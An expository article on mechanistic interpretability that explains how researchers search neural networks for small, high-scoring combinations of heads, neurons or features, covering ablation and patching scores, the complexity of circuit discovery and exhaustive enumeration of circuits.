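# Searching neural networks for small, high-scoring combinations of features: exhaustive and stochastic methods

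## What is searched, what is scored and how many combinations there are

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output by passing it through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training sets the numbers used in that arithmetic, often billions of them, and nobody labels what the intermediate results represent. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out which parts of a network produce a particular behaviour and what those parts compute.

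Much of this work becomes a search problem. A researcher has n *components* and suspects that a small group of them does something together. The researcher also has a *score*, a number that measures how well any given group does. A group of k components is a *combination*, and the researcher wants the one with the highest score.

The highest-scoring combination may not explain anything about the network, because the score may be badly chosen. A lucky guess can also identify a real mechanism without anyone having shown that no other combination scores higher.

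### The components

Most of the examples come from transformers, the design behind today's language models. For each token (a word or a piece of one), a transformer keeps a running list of numbers, the *residual stream*, and each layer adds to it. *Attention heads* carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. *Multilayer perceptrons*, or MLPs, work on each token separately, and a single unit inside one is a *neuron*. All of these units read from the same stream and add their output to it, so *CircuitKIT* (2026) can draw the network as a graph, with an *edge* wherever one unit's output feeds another's input. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that researchers still use as a test bed, has 144 attention heads and twelve MLPs. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, counts roughly 32,000 edges among them.

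Researchers can also create components by training a *sparse autoencoder*, a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. They hope that each entry, or *feature*, represents one recognisable thing. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) released such dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, and *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) did the same for every layer of Gemma 3. The download page for one set, Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, lists dictionaries with 16k, 64k, 256k and 1m entries and generally recommends the middle two sizes.

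*Labelled concepts*, by contrast, come from outside the network. They are tags, such as "cat" or "white", that people or a labelling model have attached to regions of images. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, search logical formulas built from these tags, such as (cat OR car) AND white, to find the one that best matches the image regions where a neuron fires.

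### Ablation, patching and circuits

To learn what a component does, researchers change its activation (its output on a given input). *Ablation* replaces the activation with zero or with an average over many inputs. *Patching* replaces it with the same component's activation on another input. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), uses patching because it gives a component only values that the component would really take.

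The most studied test case is indirect object identification. The network has to continue "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to" with "Anna". Researchers measure the *logit difference*, which is the network's raw output for the right name minus its raw output for the wrong one. They then compare this clean prompt with a corrupted one, such as a prompt with three unrelated names, where no repeated name indicates the answer.

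Patching can run in either direction. *Noising* runs the network on the clean prompt and corrupts one component, while *denoising* runs it on the corrupted prompt and restores one. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that these measure different quantities. Restoring head 9.9 of GPT-2 small (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero) recovers 2.575 of logit difference, more than any other head. Corrupting it lowers the logit difference by only 0.294, which ranks it twelfth.

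A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components that researchers believe produces a given behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) formally defines it as a subgraph that contains at least one path from the network's inputs to its outputs. Researchers usually test a circuit by keeping it and ablating everything else. The definition does not limit a circuit's size. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), which examines how a language model learns a task from examples in its prompt, 79 heads preserved about 60% of the margin, and the final set contained 189.

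### Why the best single components may not be enough

Scoring each component alone and taking the top k can fail, partly because a network often spreads a feature over several neurons, each of which also responds to other things. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for neurons in the Pythia language models that respond to compound words such as "social security". Some single neurons looked nearly perfect on the test data but fired for many different unrelated phrases in a wider sample of text. Summing the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" almost completely from everything else.

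*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) describes a mechanism for this, at least in small networks that compute logical formulas. To detect "x3 and x6", a network can send both inputs to the same few neurons, such as neurons 4 and 10, each of which computes the AND separately. Those neurons also help detect other pairs of inputs, so the signal for "x3 and x6" is hard to identify from either neuron alone but clear from the two together.

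Gurnee and colleagues caution that a probe that does badly with one neuron and well with three may be detecting one feature spread across neurons, or three separate features that together make up the target, such as "living", "female" and "plays soccer". Sparse autoencoders do not remove the need for combinations, although they are designed to untangle such mixtures. Mueller and colleagues found autoencoder features no better than plain neurons on one of their benchmark's two tracks.

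Redundancy hides components in another way. In the indirect-object circuit, three "name-mover" heads help write the correct name to the output. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the margin moved by only 0.28 from its original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Ablating all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. When heads were ranked by their single ablations, a random backup outranked a random other head only about 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. Ranking them by how much each head's effect grew after the three name-movers were ablated raised that to 94%. Gong and colleagues also prove that a fully dormant backup can look identical to a useless component on every measurement that tests one component at a time in the intact network.

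*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) makes a related theoretical point. If several components each carry enough of a signal to flip a decision, patching any one of them can flip it, while ablating any one of them changes nothing. A researcher who used only patching would therefore judge every component decisive, and one who used only ablation would judge them all dispensable.

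Both cases are examples of *interaction*, the part of a combination's score that the separate effects of its components do not add up to. For two components x and y and a score s that is zero for the empty set,

I(x, y) = s({x, y}) − s({x}) − s({y}).

Larger groups have interactions of their own. Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that the joint effect of patching a set of k components equals the sum of the single effects plus one interaction term for each of the 2^k − k − 1 subsets with two or more components. The 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit have about 67 million such terms, and measuring heads one at a time cannot reveal any of them.

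How much this matters in practice varies. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026), heads 10.0, 9.9 and 4.11 have little effect under single-head patching but contribute clearly in pairs. The evidence on the backup heads is less clear. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that three of the four backups that most resemble name-movers had about the same effect whether or not the name-movers were present. They patched in values from a corrupted prompt, whereas Gong and colleagues zeroed the heads, which may well explain the difference in results.

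Interactions can also be negative, meaning that a combination has a smaller effect than its parts' individual effects would predict. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) cites joint ablations of 20 pairs of related autoencoder features in a network for gene-expression data. The median pair did 0.74 of the damage predicted from the individual effects, and no pair did more than predicted. In a network like that, picking the components that score highest individually carries a different risk, because the top two may have much the same effect.

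### Kinds of score

*Faithfulness* measures how closely a circuit, with the rest of the network switched off or replaced, reproduces the full network's output. Mueller and colleagues define it as a ratio,

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is the logit difference, C the circuit, N the full network and ∅ the network with every component ablated. If the full network has a margin of 3, the fully ablated one −1 and the circuit 2, then f = 3/4. Khadka compares whole output distributions instead of two names, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another), and rescales it to run from 0 for the empty circuit to 1 for a perfect match.

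The full network always has a faithfulness of 1, so the score is only useful under a limit on size. Mueller and colleagues therefore measure it at fixed sizes, from 0.1% of the components upwards. They also point out that researchers use "faithfulness" both for finding the components that help performance and for matching the network's behaviour, including its flaws. A search for the best performance will leave out GPT-2 small's two "negative name-mover" heads, which push towards the wrong name, but keeping them may help to match the network's behaviour. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) notes that a ratio can also exceed 1. The 189-head circuit for in-context learning, for example, outperformed the intact network.

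The *drop when removed* measures the reverse, which is how much of the behaviour is lost when the combination is ablated and everything else is left running. The two tests can favour combinations of very different sizes. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) traces how four models represent whether a thing is alive. Ablating the 20 top-ranked edges brought faithfulness below 0.1 in all four, although the circuits that could reproduce the behaviour on their own were often large.

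Removing more heads doesn't always lower the score more. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues ablated the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit, the logit difference fell by 4.75. When they ablated all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help while the circuit is working but push towards the wrong name once it is gone. This is a problem for any search that assumes the score only rises or only falls as a combination grows.

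Both of these scores depend on what the researcher substitutes for the missing activations, and *CircuitKIT* warns that this choice can reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports faithfulness, sufficiency, necessity and size separately for each circuit, which makes it harder to present only the most favorable number.

*Probe accuracy* measures how well a simple classifier can predict a property from the chosen components. Gurnee and colleagues train classifiers that may use at most k neurons and score them by F1, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases found. Developers of sparse autoencoders use a similar test. For example, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports the accuracy of the best one or five features over 113 tasks. Both of these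 methods only select which activations the classifier receives. *K-MSHC* (Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty, 2025) instead changes the network's computation by switching attention heads on and off, then tests how well a classifier can separate right from wrong examples in the final layer.

Researchers score labelled concepts by their *overlap with a neuron's firing*. They mark the places where the neuron's activation is high, commonly its top 0.5%, and the places where a formula combining concepts is true. They then divide the number of places in both sets by the number in either, a ratio known as intersection over union. In La Rosa and Gilpin's toy image of six positions, a neuron fires at positions 1, 2 and 3. One concept covers positions 1, 2, 5 and 6, and scores 2/5. Another covers 1, 2 and 4, and scores 2/4. Joining them with AND leaves positions 1 and 2, which raises the score to 2/3.

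### How many combinations there are

The number of ways to choose k components from n is

C(n, k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!),

where n! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n. Going from k to k + 1 multiplies the count by (n − k)/(k + 1). With 144 heads, the step from pairs to triples costs a factor of 47. With 16,384 features, the smallest common dictionary, it costs a factor of 5,461.

The running times below assume 10 milliseconds for a score that needs a new run of the network, such as faithfulness, and 1 millisecond for one that needs less computation, such as a small probe on stored activations. These are illustrative round figures, and actual times depend on the network, the hardware and the number of test inputs.

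| Components | Size of combination | Number of combinations | Time per score | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 144 heads | 2 | 10,296 | 10 ms | under 2 minutes |
| 144 heads | 3 | 487,344 | 10 ms | 81 minutes |
| 144 heads | 4 | 17,178,876 | 10 ms | 2 days |
| 144 heads | 5 | 481,008,528 | 10 ms | 56 days |
| 32,000 edges | 2 | about 512 million | 10 ms | 59 days |
| 16,384 features | 2 | about 134 million | 1 ms | 37 hours |
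| 16,384 features | 3 | about 7.3 × 10^11 | 1 ms | 23 years |
| 1,000,000 features | 2 | about 5 × 10^11 | 1 ms | 16 years |

A thousand computers would take between eight and nine days to check every set of three features from 16,384, and about 95 years to check every set of four. Published circuits are much larger than four or five components. There are about 3 × 10^28 ways to choose 26 heads from the 144 in GPT-2 small. If a circuit can be any size, n components give 2^n combinations, or roughly 2 × 10^43 for those 144 heads.

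The number of logical formulas grows even faster, because each extra concept also adds a choice of connective. La Rosa and Gilpin count the formulas of up to n concepts, from a vocabulary of L concepts and with o connectives, as the sum over k from 1 to n of o^(k−1) × L(L−1)…(L−k+1). Six concepts and three connectives (OR, AND, AND NOT) give 96 formulas of one or two concepts, compared with 15 plain pairs. For the setting used in most work on these explanations, they give a total of 2.8 × 10^14 operations.

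### Ways to search

*Exhaustive search* scores every combination in the space. *Guaranteed search* is any method, exhaustive or not, that proves its answer is the best in the stated space or meets a stated condition. *Greedy search* adds or removes one component at a time and never undoes a step. Khadka describes ACDC, a well-known program for finding circuits, as pruning edges greedily. *Beam search* builds combinations step by step and keeps only a fixed number of the best partial ones. It has been the usual choice for logical formulas. *Stochastic search* uses random draws to decide what to score next. Most often, it repeatedly makes small random changes to a combination and uses a rule to decide which changes to keep.

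### A six-component example

A toy problem makes it easier to compare these methods, since anyone can check the right answer by hand. There are six components with separate values a = 5, b = 4, c = 3, d = 2, e = 0 and f = 0. A combination's score is the sum of its components' values, plus an extra 12 if it contains both e and f. The task is to find the best pair, and there are C(6, 2) = 15 to choose from:

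| | b | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 9 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| **b** | | 7 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| **c** | | | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| **d** | | | | 2 | 2 |
| **e** | | | | | 12 |

The best pair, {e, f}, scores 12, while the two best single features, {a, b}, score 9 together. The difference between the best possible score and the score found is the *optimality gap*, which is 3 here. For triples the gap is 5, because the best triple, {a, e, f}, scores 17 and the three best single features, {a, b, c}, score 12 together.

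Fourteen of the fifteen pairs have no interaction, so the single values predict their scores exactly. The exception is the pair e and f. If the score measures what a combination can do when everything else is off, e and f are like two halves of a mechanism, each useless without the other. If it measures the drop when a combination is removed, they are like a component and its backup, where the damage shows only once both are gone. If a seventh component g had the value 0 and did not interact with any other component, the single scores would rank it the same as e and f.

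## How hard the search is in the worst case

A search can be easy even when the number of combinations is huge. Suppose an engineer wants the cheapest set of cables that connects 50 towns. If a cable can run between any two towns, there are more than 10^81 ways to connect them all without a redundant cable. The engineer can still find the cheapest quickly by repeatedly adding the cheapest cable between two towns that are not yet connected, directly or through other towns. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, use this problem to warn against judging difficulty by the number of candidates. They also prove that, under standard conjectures, many versions of circuit finding have no efficient algorithm.

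### Classes of difficulty

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in *polynomial time*, where the number of steps grows no faster than n^c for a problem of size n and a fixed c. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems where an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. One example is whether a network contains a circuit of at most 20 neurons that gives the full network's output on one input. We can check a proposed circuit with a single run, even though finding one may be slow.

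A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and *NP-complete* if it is also in NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists (the conjecture P ≠ NP). NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If the conjecture is true, every polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem fails on some instances, but it may still succeed on most of the instances that matter in practice.

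Some problems appear harder still, because even checking a proposed solution is slow. Suppose the 20-neuron circuit must match the full network on every possible input. If the network has 100 on/off inputs, a direct check takes 2^100 runs. Problems of this form ("is there a circuit such that, for all inputs, ...") belong to the class *Σ₂ᵖ*, read "sigma-two-p". It contains the problems that would be in NP if a machine could answer any NP question in one step.

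### Why a small k may not help

Researchers often want small combinations, but exhaustive search can be impractical even for these. Scoring every set of k components takes about n^k steps, which is polynomial in n for a fixed k. At a millisecond per score, one computer would need 95,000 years to score every set of four features from 16,384.

A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* in k if some algorithm solves it in f(k) × n^c steps, where f can be any function but c does not depend on k. With 2^k × n steps, for example, the same search would take about 262,000 steps, or less than five minutes. Some NP-hard problems have algorithms like this. One is placing cameras on k street corners in a city so that every street has a camera at one or both ends. An algorithm can pick any street without a camera, try placing one at each end in turn, and repeat until the k cameras run out. This creates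 at most 2^k branches, however large the city is.

Nobody knows a similar trick for finding *cliques*, groups of people who all know each other. Every known method for finding a clique of k people among n has a running time that grows as n to a power that increases with k. A problem is *W[1]-hard* if a fixed-parameter algorithm for it would give one for cliques too, so W[1]-hardness is evidence, though not proof, that k has to stay in the exponent of n.

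The parameter can be the size of the combination, the network's depth, its largest weight or several such quantities together, so the meaning of a hardness result depends on which ones it covers.

### Choosing input features

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) applied these classes to explanations that pick out input features instead of internal components. A *sufficient reason* is a set of features whose values determine the output, whatever values the other features take. In a network with no hidden layers, each feature contributes separately to a weighted sum, and finding a smallest sufficient reason takes polynomial time. In multilayer perceptrons (here, whole networks with hidden layers), deciding whether a sufficient reason with at most k features exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems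 in that class. Deciding whether flipping at most k features can change the output is NP-complete. Barceló and colleagues also prove that some such questions are harder for deep networks than for shallow ones.

Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, studies how to prove that a system can do without an input. This is coNP-complete even for a single input if the system is given as a compact circuit rather than a full table of responses. (*coNP* is the counterpart of NP in which one counterexample refutes a claim, but confirming it may require checking every case.) If every combination of input values can occur, the only smallest sufficient set consists of the inputs that each change the response in at least one case. If some combinations never occur, there may be several smallest sets. For instance, when two sensors always agree, either can replace the other, so an auditor has to choose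 a set as well as check it. Choosing a sufficient set within a fixed size limit is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

Simas also tested a trained digit classifier that reads sixteen image blocks, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks were enough to preserve its predictions on all 510 distinct held-out inputs, but it took fifteen to preserve them on all 4^16 (about 4.3 billion) possible inputs.

### Choosing internal components

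Adolfi and colleagues applied the analysis to components inside the network. They study multilayer perceptrons and treat each neuron as a component. Most of their proofs use networks whose output is 0 or 1. The table gives their results for five kinds of set that a researcher might look for, each with a limit on its size.

| Set to find | One input | All inputs | Hidden layers in the proof | Further parameters covered |
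|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sufficient circuit*: gives the full network's output on its own | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | 2 (3 for all inputs) | input neurons, largest bias, depth and width of the circuit |
| *Ablation set*: changes the output when ablated | NP-complete | NP-hard | 3 | input neurons, largest bias |
| *Clamping set*: changes the output when held at a given value | NP-complete | NP-hard | 1 | largest bias |
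| *Patching set*: produces another input's output when given that input's activations | NP-complete | NP-hard | 3 | largest bias |
| *Necessary circuit*: shares a neuron with every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard | 2 | input neurons |

All five problems remain W[1]-hard, or harder, even when the network's depth, number of output neurons, largest weight and the size of the set are taken together as parameters. The last column lists what else each result covers. The problems therefore stay hard in shallow networks, and clamping is hard even with a single hidden layer. Adolfi and colleagues also show that finding a smallest sufficient reason, the input-feature problem, is NP-hard with only one hidden layer.

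None of these results covers the network's width or its total number of neurons. If both depth and width are small, finding a sufficient circuit becomes fixed-parameter tractable, but only because the whole network is then small enough to search exhaustively.

Finding a sufficient circuit for one input is NP-complete, so researchers can translate it into *satisfiability*, the problem of making a logical formula true, and use solvers that often work well after decades of engineering. An efficient translation of this kind probably doesn't exist for circuits that must be sufficient on all inputs. Adolfi and colleagues think this difference in difficulty partly explains why some circuits look faithful on a test set but fail elsewhere. That is plausible, but testing on too few inputs would cause the same failure even if the search were easy.

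### Turning cliques into circuits

The proof for sufficient circuits turns any clique problem into a circuit problem. Take four people, A, B, C and D, and suppose that the pairs AB, AC, BC and CD know each other. Are there three people who all know each other? The construction gives a network of ten neurons:

- one input neuron, which is on;
- four "person" neurons, which turn on when the input neuron is on;
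- four "pair" neurons, each of which turns on only if both of its people are on;
- one output neuron, which turns on only if at least three pair neurons are on.

The full network outputs 1, and the problem is to find a circuit of at most eight neurons that does too. The circuit needs the input neuron, the output neuron and at least three pair neurons, which leaves at most three neurons for people. Three pairs can involve just three people only if all three know each other. A, B and C do, so the circuit exists. If the pairs were AB, BC, CD and DA, any three of them would involve all four people, so the smallest circuit would have nine neurons.

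For a clique of k people, the limit on the circuit's size is k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2, which allows one neuron for each pair, one for each person and one at each end. An algorithm that quickly found small circuits in every network would therefore quickly find cliques in every group of people. The network always has four layers and no weight above 1, and the circuit's size depends only on k, so limits on depth, weights and circuit size don't make the problem easier.

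### Approximate and randomised answers

A researcher might settle for a set slightly larger than the smallest. Adolfi and colleagues list all five problems as impossible to approximate in this way, again under standard conjectures, but their proofs differ in strength. For ablation, clamping, patching and necessary circuits, they rule out any constant factor, so no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee, for example, a set at most ten times as large as the smallest. For sufficient circuits, they rule out methods that can get as close as desired to the smallest size by using more computing time. That proof alone leaves open a guarantee of, say, twice the smallest size.

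These proofs allow the size to be approximate but require the output to be exactly right. A researcher who accepts a faithfulness of 0.9 is solving a different problem, and Adolfi and colleagues leave approximate outputs to future work.

Randomness does not appear to help in the worst case either. Adolfi and colleagues consider three kinds of randomised or error-prone algorithm: those that always run in polynomial time and err on only a few instances, those that always run in polynomial time and are right with high probability on any instance, and those that are always right but only usually fast. They conclude that none of these can solve the hard problems. This conclusion is less secure than the others because they give only a sketch of the proof, which relies on further conjectures.

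### Problems that stay easy

Some weaker questions have fast algorithms. A *quasi-minimal* circuit is a sufficient circuit with at least one neuron whose removal would make it insufficient, although other neurons in it may be superfluous. A form of binary search finds such a circuit in about n log n steps. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that ACDC, which prunes one component at a time, sometimes gives interesting results because it is well suited to this easier problem. It is still unknown whether a fast algorithm can find a sufficient circuit with no superfluous neurons when the circuit may be of any size.

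Finding neurons that each fire strongly on one set of inputs and weakly on another is also easy, because an algorithm can test every neuron separately. Checking whether a small group contains backups is easy too. A researcher needs at most 2^20 runs, or about three hours at 10 milliseconds per run, to confirm that no ablation within a group of 20 components changes the output on one input.

### A limit on searches that see only scores

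The hardness results apply even to an algorithm that can read every weight in the network. An earlier paper by Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (2024), uses this point to challenge the common hope in cognitive science that observing and altering every unit of a network offers a shortcut to understanding it.

Many searches have much less to go on. They score a combination, look at the result and decide what to score next. For these there is a simple limit that does not depend on any conjecture. Suppose that one of N combinations scores 1, all the others score 0, and the winner is equally likely to be any of them. Until the search reaches the winner, every score is 0, and each 0 reveals only that one more combination is not the winner. Whatever rule the search follows, its choices up to that point form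 a list fixed in advance. If the search never repeats itself, the winner is equally likely to be anywhere on that list, so the average number of scorings is

(1 + 2 + … + N) / N = (N + 1) / 2.

Choosing the list of combinations at random, as a stochastic search does, doesn't change the average number of scorings, because that average is the same for every list. Drawing combinations at random without keeping track of earlier draws is worse, taking N scorings on average.

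Finding the best of the 15 pairs in the six-component example takes 8 evaluations on average. For sets of four heads in GPT-2 small, the average is about 8.6 million evaluations, which would take roughly a day at 10 milliseconds each. A search that scored a million different triples from 16,384 features would have about a 1 in 730,000 chance of finding the best one.

Real scores are rarely this flat, because the scores of single components often partly predict the scores of their combinations. But parts of the space can be flat, as they are around e and f in the six-component example and around fully dormant backup heads.

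The limit also depends on which sets the search may score. Suppose that every set containing the right four heads scores 1, even if it contains others. The search can then find all four in 144 scorings by ablating each of the 144 heads in turn from the full network. A search needs some structure like this to beat the average of (N + 1)/2 scorings.

### Worst cases and trained networks

The networks in these proofs encode cliques and similar puzzles, and ordinary training may never produce networks like them. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have a structure that makes circuits easier to find, but they defend worst-case analysis on the grounds that researchers know little about which instances are typical. They also point out that transformers contain multilayer perceptrons, so the results are relevant to searches for neurons in language models. This shows that some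 possible transformers are hard to search, but leaves open whether GPT-2 small is one of them.

Adolfi and colleagues think such a helpful structure is unlikely, based on experiments in which circuit-finding methods disagreed with one another or returned circuits that were unfaithful or larger than necessary. This evidence is indirect at best, because a method can also fail when its score is noisy or its approximations are poor. And without knowing the best circuit, nobody can measure how much worse a method's result is.

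Redundancy is one kind of structure that could shorten the search. If M of the N combinations are equally good and lie at random among the rest, the average number of scorings needed to find one of them falls to (N + 1)/(M + 1). With 1,000 equally good sets among the 17 million sets of four heads, that is about 17,000 scorings, or less than three minutes. Trained networks do contain redundancy, such as the backup heads in GPT-2 small. But Adolfi and colleagues note that the equally good sets may be competing explanations of the same behaviour.

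To find out how common good circuits are, researchers would have to count them in trained networks. Counting the sufficient circuits for one input is *#P-complete*, which makes it at least as hard as every problem in NP and probably harder. Méloux and colleagues counted circuits in very small networks, with two inputs and two hidden layers, that they had trained to compute logic gates. Even for networks this small, they had to restrict the count to circuits that left out more than 30% of the components.

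The digit classifier is a clearer example of helpful structure, although it concerns inputs rather than internal components. Simas could determine the predictions for all 4.3 billion inputs without running them, because the classifier was a decision tree. Each leaf assigns a single prediction to a block of inputs, so comparing the leaves was enough. In a language model, researchers would first have to find and verify a comparable structure, which Simas counts as additional work.

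## Scoring every combination

If a space is small enough, a program can score every combination in it, so the hardness results make no practical difference. The researcher doesn't need to assume that single components predict a combination's score, or that the score rises as the combination grows.

### Running an enumeration

A program can write each combination of n components as a string of n zeros and ones, with a 1 for every component it contains. Counting in binary from 0 to 2^n − 1 then lists every combination of every size exactly once. To list only sets of three, the program can go through them in dictionary order: {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} and so on.

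An exhaustive search can also skip many combinations. A network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output has 18 connections, which form 262,144 subsets. A connection that leads to a dead end can't change the output, so a circuit containing one duplicates the circuit without it. Only 9,625 circuits remain if every connection has to lie on a path from an input to the output, the circuit has to use both inputs, and a neuron with no remaining inputs counts as switched off. The table gives the same count for other widths.

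| Neurons per hidden layer | Connections | All subsets | Circuits left after skipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1,024 | 69 |
| 3 | 18 | 262,144 | 9,625 |
| 4 | 28 | about 268 million | about 4.3 million |
| 5 | 40 | about 1.1 × 10^12 | about 7.3 billion |

Skipping cuts the work by a factor of about 150 at width five, but still leaves almost 1,700 times as many combinations as at width four. Researchers can shorten the list further by limiting the size of the combinations or by keeping only components that pass a quick screening test. Any guarantee then covers only the remaining combinations.

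Scoring in batches also saves time. The network's weights are the same for every combination, so a processor can run many copies of a prompt at once, each with its own mask of zeros and ones that switches components off. Layers before the first ablated component are unaffected, so the program can run them once per prompt and store their activations. Storing the scores is rarely a problem. For example, the scores for all 481 million sets of five heads in GPT-2 small would fit in about two gigabytes.

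### What the full list adds

Enumeration gives the score of every combination, including all ties and near-ties, whereas most searches return only one combination or a few. It also proves that no combination in the space scores higher than the best one found.

In the six-component example, the best of the 20 triples is {a, e, f}, with a score of 17. The next three are {b, e, f}, {c, e, f} and {d, e, f}, with scores of 16, 15 and 14, and the next best score is 12. All four leading triples contain e and f, while replacing a with b lowers the score by only one point. This suggests that e and f matter more than a, which a researcher who saw only the best triple might miss.

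A stored list can also answer later questions without new runs of the network. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping*, the study of a gene-expression network, used eight groups of three features, and ablated every single feature, pair and triple within each group. The seven resulting effects d are what a researcher needs to calculate the three-way interaction:

I(A, B, C) = d(ABC) − d(AB) − d(AC) − d(BC) + d(A) + d(B) + d(C).

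The proof that nothing scores higher depends on how accurate the scores are. A score is usually an average over a limited number of measurements, and with too few of them the top entry of a long list may owe its place partly to chance. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* includes a bound on the number needed. If each score averages K independent measurements that lie within a range of width B, then

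K ≥ (B² / 2ε²) × ln(2N / α)

is enough to put all N scores within ε of their true values at once, with probability at least 1 − α. For scores between 0 and 1, with ε and α both 0.05, a list of 1,024 combinations needs about 2,100 measurements per score. A list of 481 million needs about 4,700. A winner that leads by more than 2ε, or 0.1 here, is then the true best with at least 95% probability. The bound doesn't apply directly to logit differences, which have no fixed range.

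### Many circuits for the same behaviour

Méloux and colleagues used enumeration to find out whether only one explanation would pass the usual tests. They trained a network of the shape described above, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every circuit as if it were a separate network and found 85 perfect circuits, meaning circuits that made no errors on their validation data.

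The search found an average of 535.8 interpretations per perfect circuit, or 45,543 in total. Each interpretation assigns a logic gate to every neuron so that the gates match the neurons' activations.

A second network of the same shape has 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 interpretations. One of these circuits has 24 interpretations, because the logic function a neuron computes depends on the activation threshold above which it counts as "on". For example, one neuron is most active when both inputs are 0 and least active when both are 1. With a threshold of 0.321, it is on only when both inputs are 0, so it computes NOR ("neither input is 1"). With a threshold of −0.003, it is on unless both inputs are 1, so it computes NAND ("the inputs are not both 1"). Later neurons allow similar choices. All 24 interpretations describe the same weights and activations, so some of the disagreement between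 them comes from the researcher's choice of threshold. Méloux and colleagues still count them as incompatible because each describes a different algorithm.

They also searched in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that implement it. To test a match, they replaced the neurons' activations with those from another input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. In the first network, they tried two algorithms for XOR. Both passed, with 159 perfect matches in total. In the second network, they tried all 56 formulas for XOR up to a certain depth, and four passed.

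As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches between algorithms and neurons rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians leave out networks where the search found nothing. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match.

Even these figures are lower bounds, because the comparison across widths covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the components. This limit always excludes at least one valid circuit, the full network, which necessarily reproduces its own behaviour. The number of interpretations is probably underestimated by more, because it grows exponentially with a circuit's size and the limit excludes the largest circuits. The search also assigned each gate to a single neuron, so it missed gates spread across several.

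Changes to training didn't make the explanations unique. Training a network to compute more gates at once reduced the number of interpretations up to four gates, but adding more gates made no further significant difference. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but raised the average number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. Méloux and colleagues also found several explanations in untrained networks that happened to compute a gate, which suggests that the criteria are partly responsible for the lack of a unique explanation.

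They then tried a larger network, trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s in the MNIST collection of digit images. It had too many possible circuits to enumerate, so they cut the network in two and searched only the last layers, a small network with three inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They found 3,209 valid circuits there. The first part kept whole is always a valid circuit, and it can be joined to any of these, so the full network has at least 3,209 valid circuits. But the circuits this guarantees differ only in the last few neurons of a network with more than a thousand.

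The numbers are this large partly because a working circuit and the same circuit with a harmless extra connection count as two, so the total includes many near-duplicates. The test is also coarse, because XOR has only four input cases and a circuit passes only if it gets all four right. Exact ties would be much rarer with a continuous score such as the logit difference, so researchers would have to look for near-ties instead.

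### Whether uniqueness matters

Méloux and colleagues take seriously the view that if an explanation predicts what a network will do and lets people control it, the existence of other explanations may be harmless. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

Finding out how the network really works requires stricter criteria. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an alternative. They find it more promising to require that an explanation account for all of the network's internal states and give a causal reason for leaving components out. They also suggest testing each explanation against several independent criteria, but accept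 that a unique explanation may be unattainable.

One sufficient circuit may be all a researcher needs to predict the output, but it isn't enough for removing the behaviour, because another circuit may still produce it after the first is gone.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that small networks trained on logic gates are very different from language models. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why. This warning is reasonable, but we can't use their counts to predict how many good circuits a language model contains.

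### Enumeration in transformers

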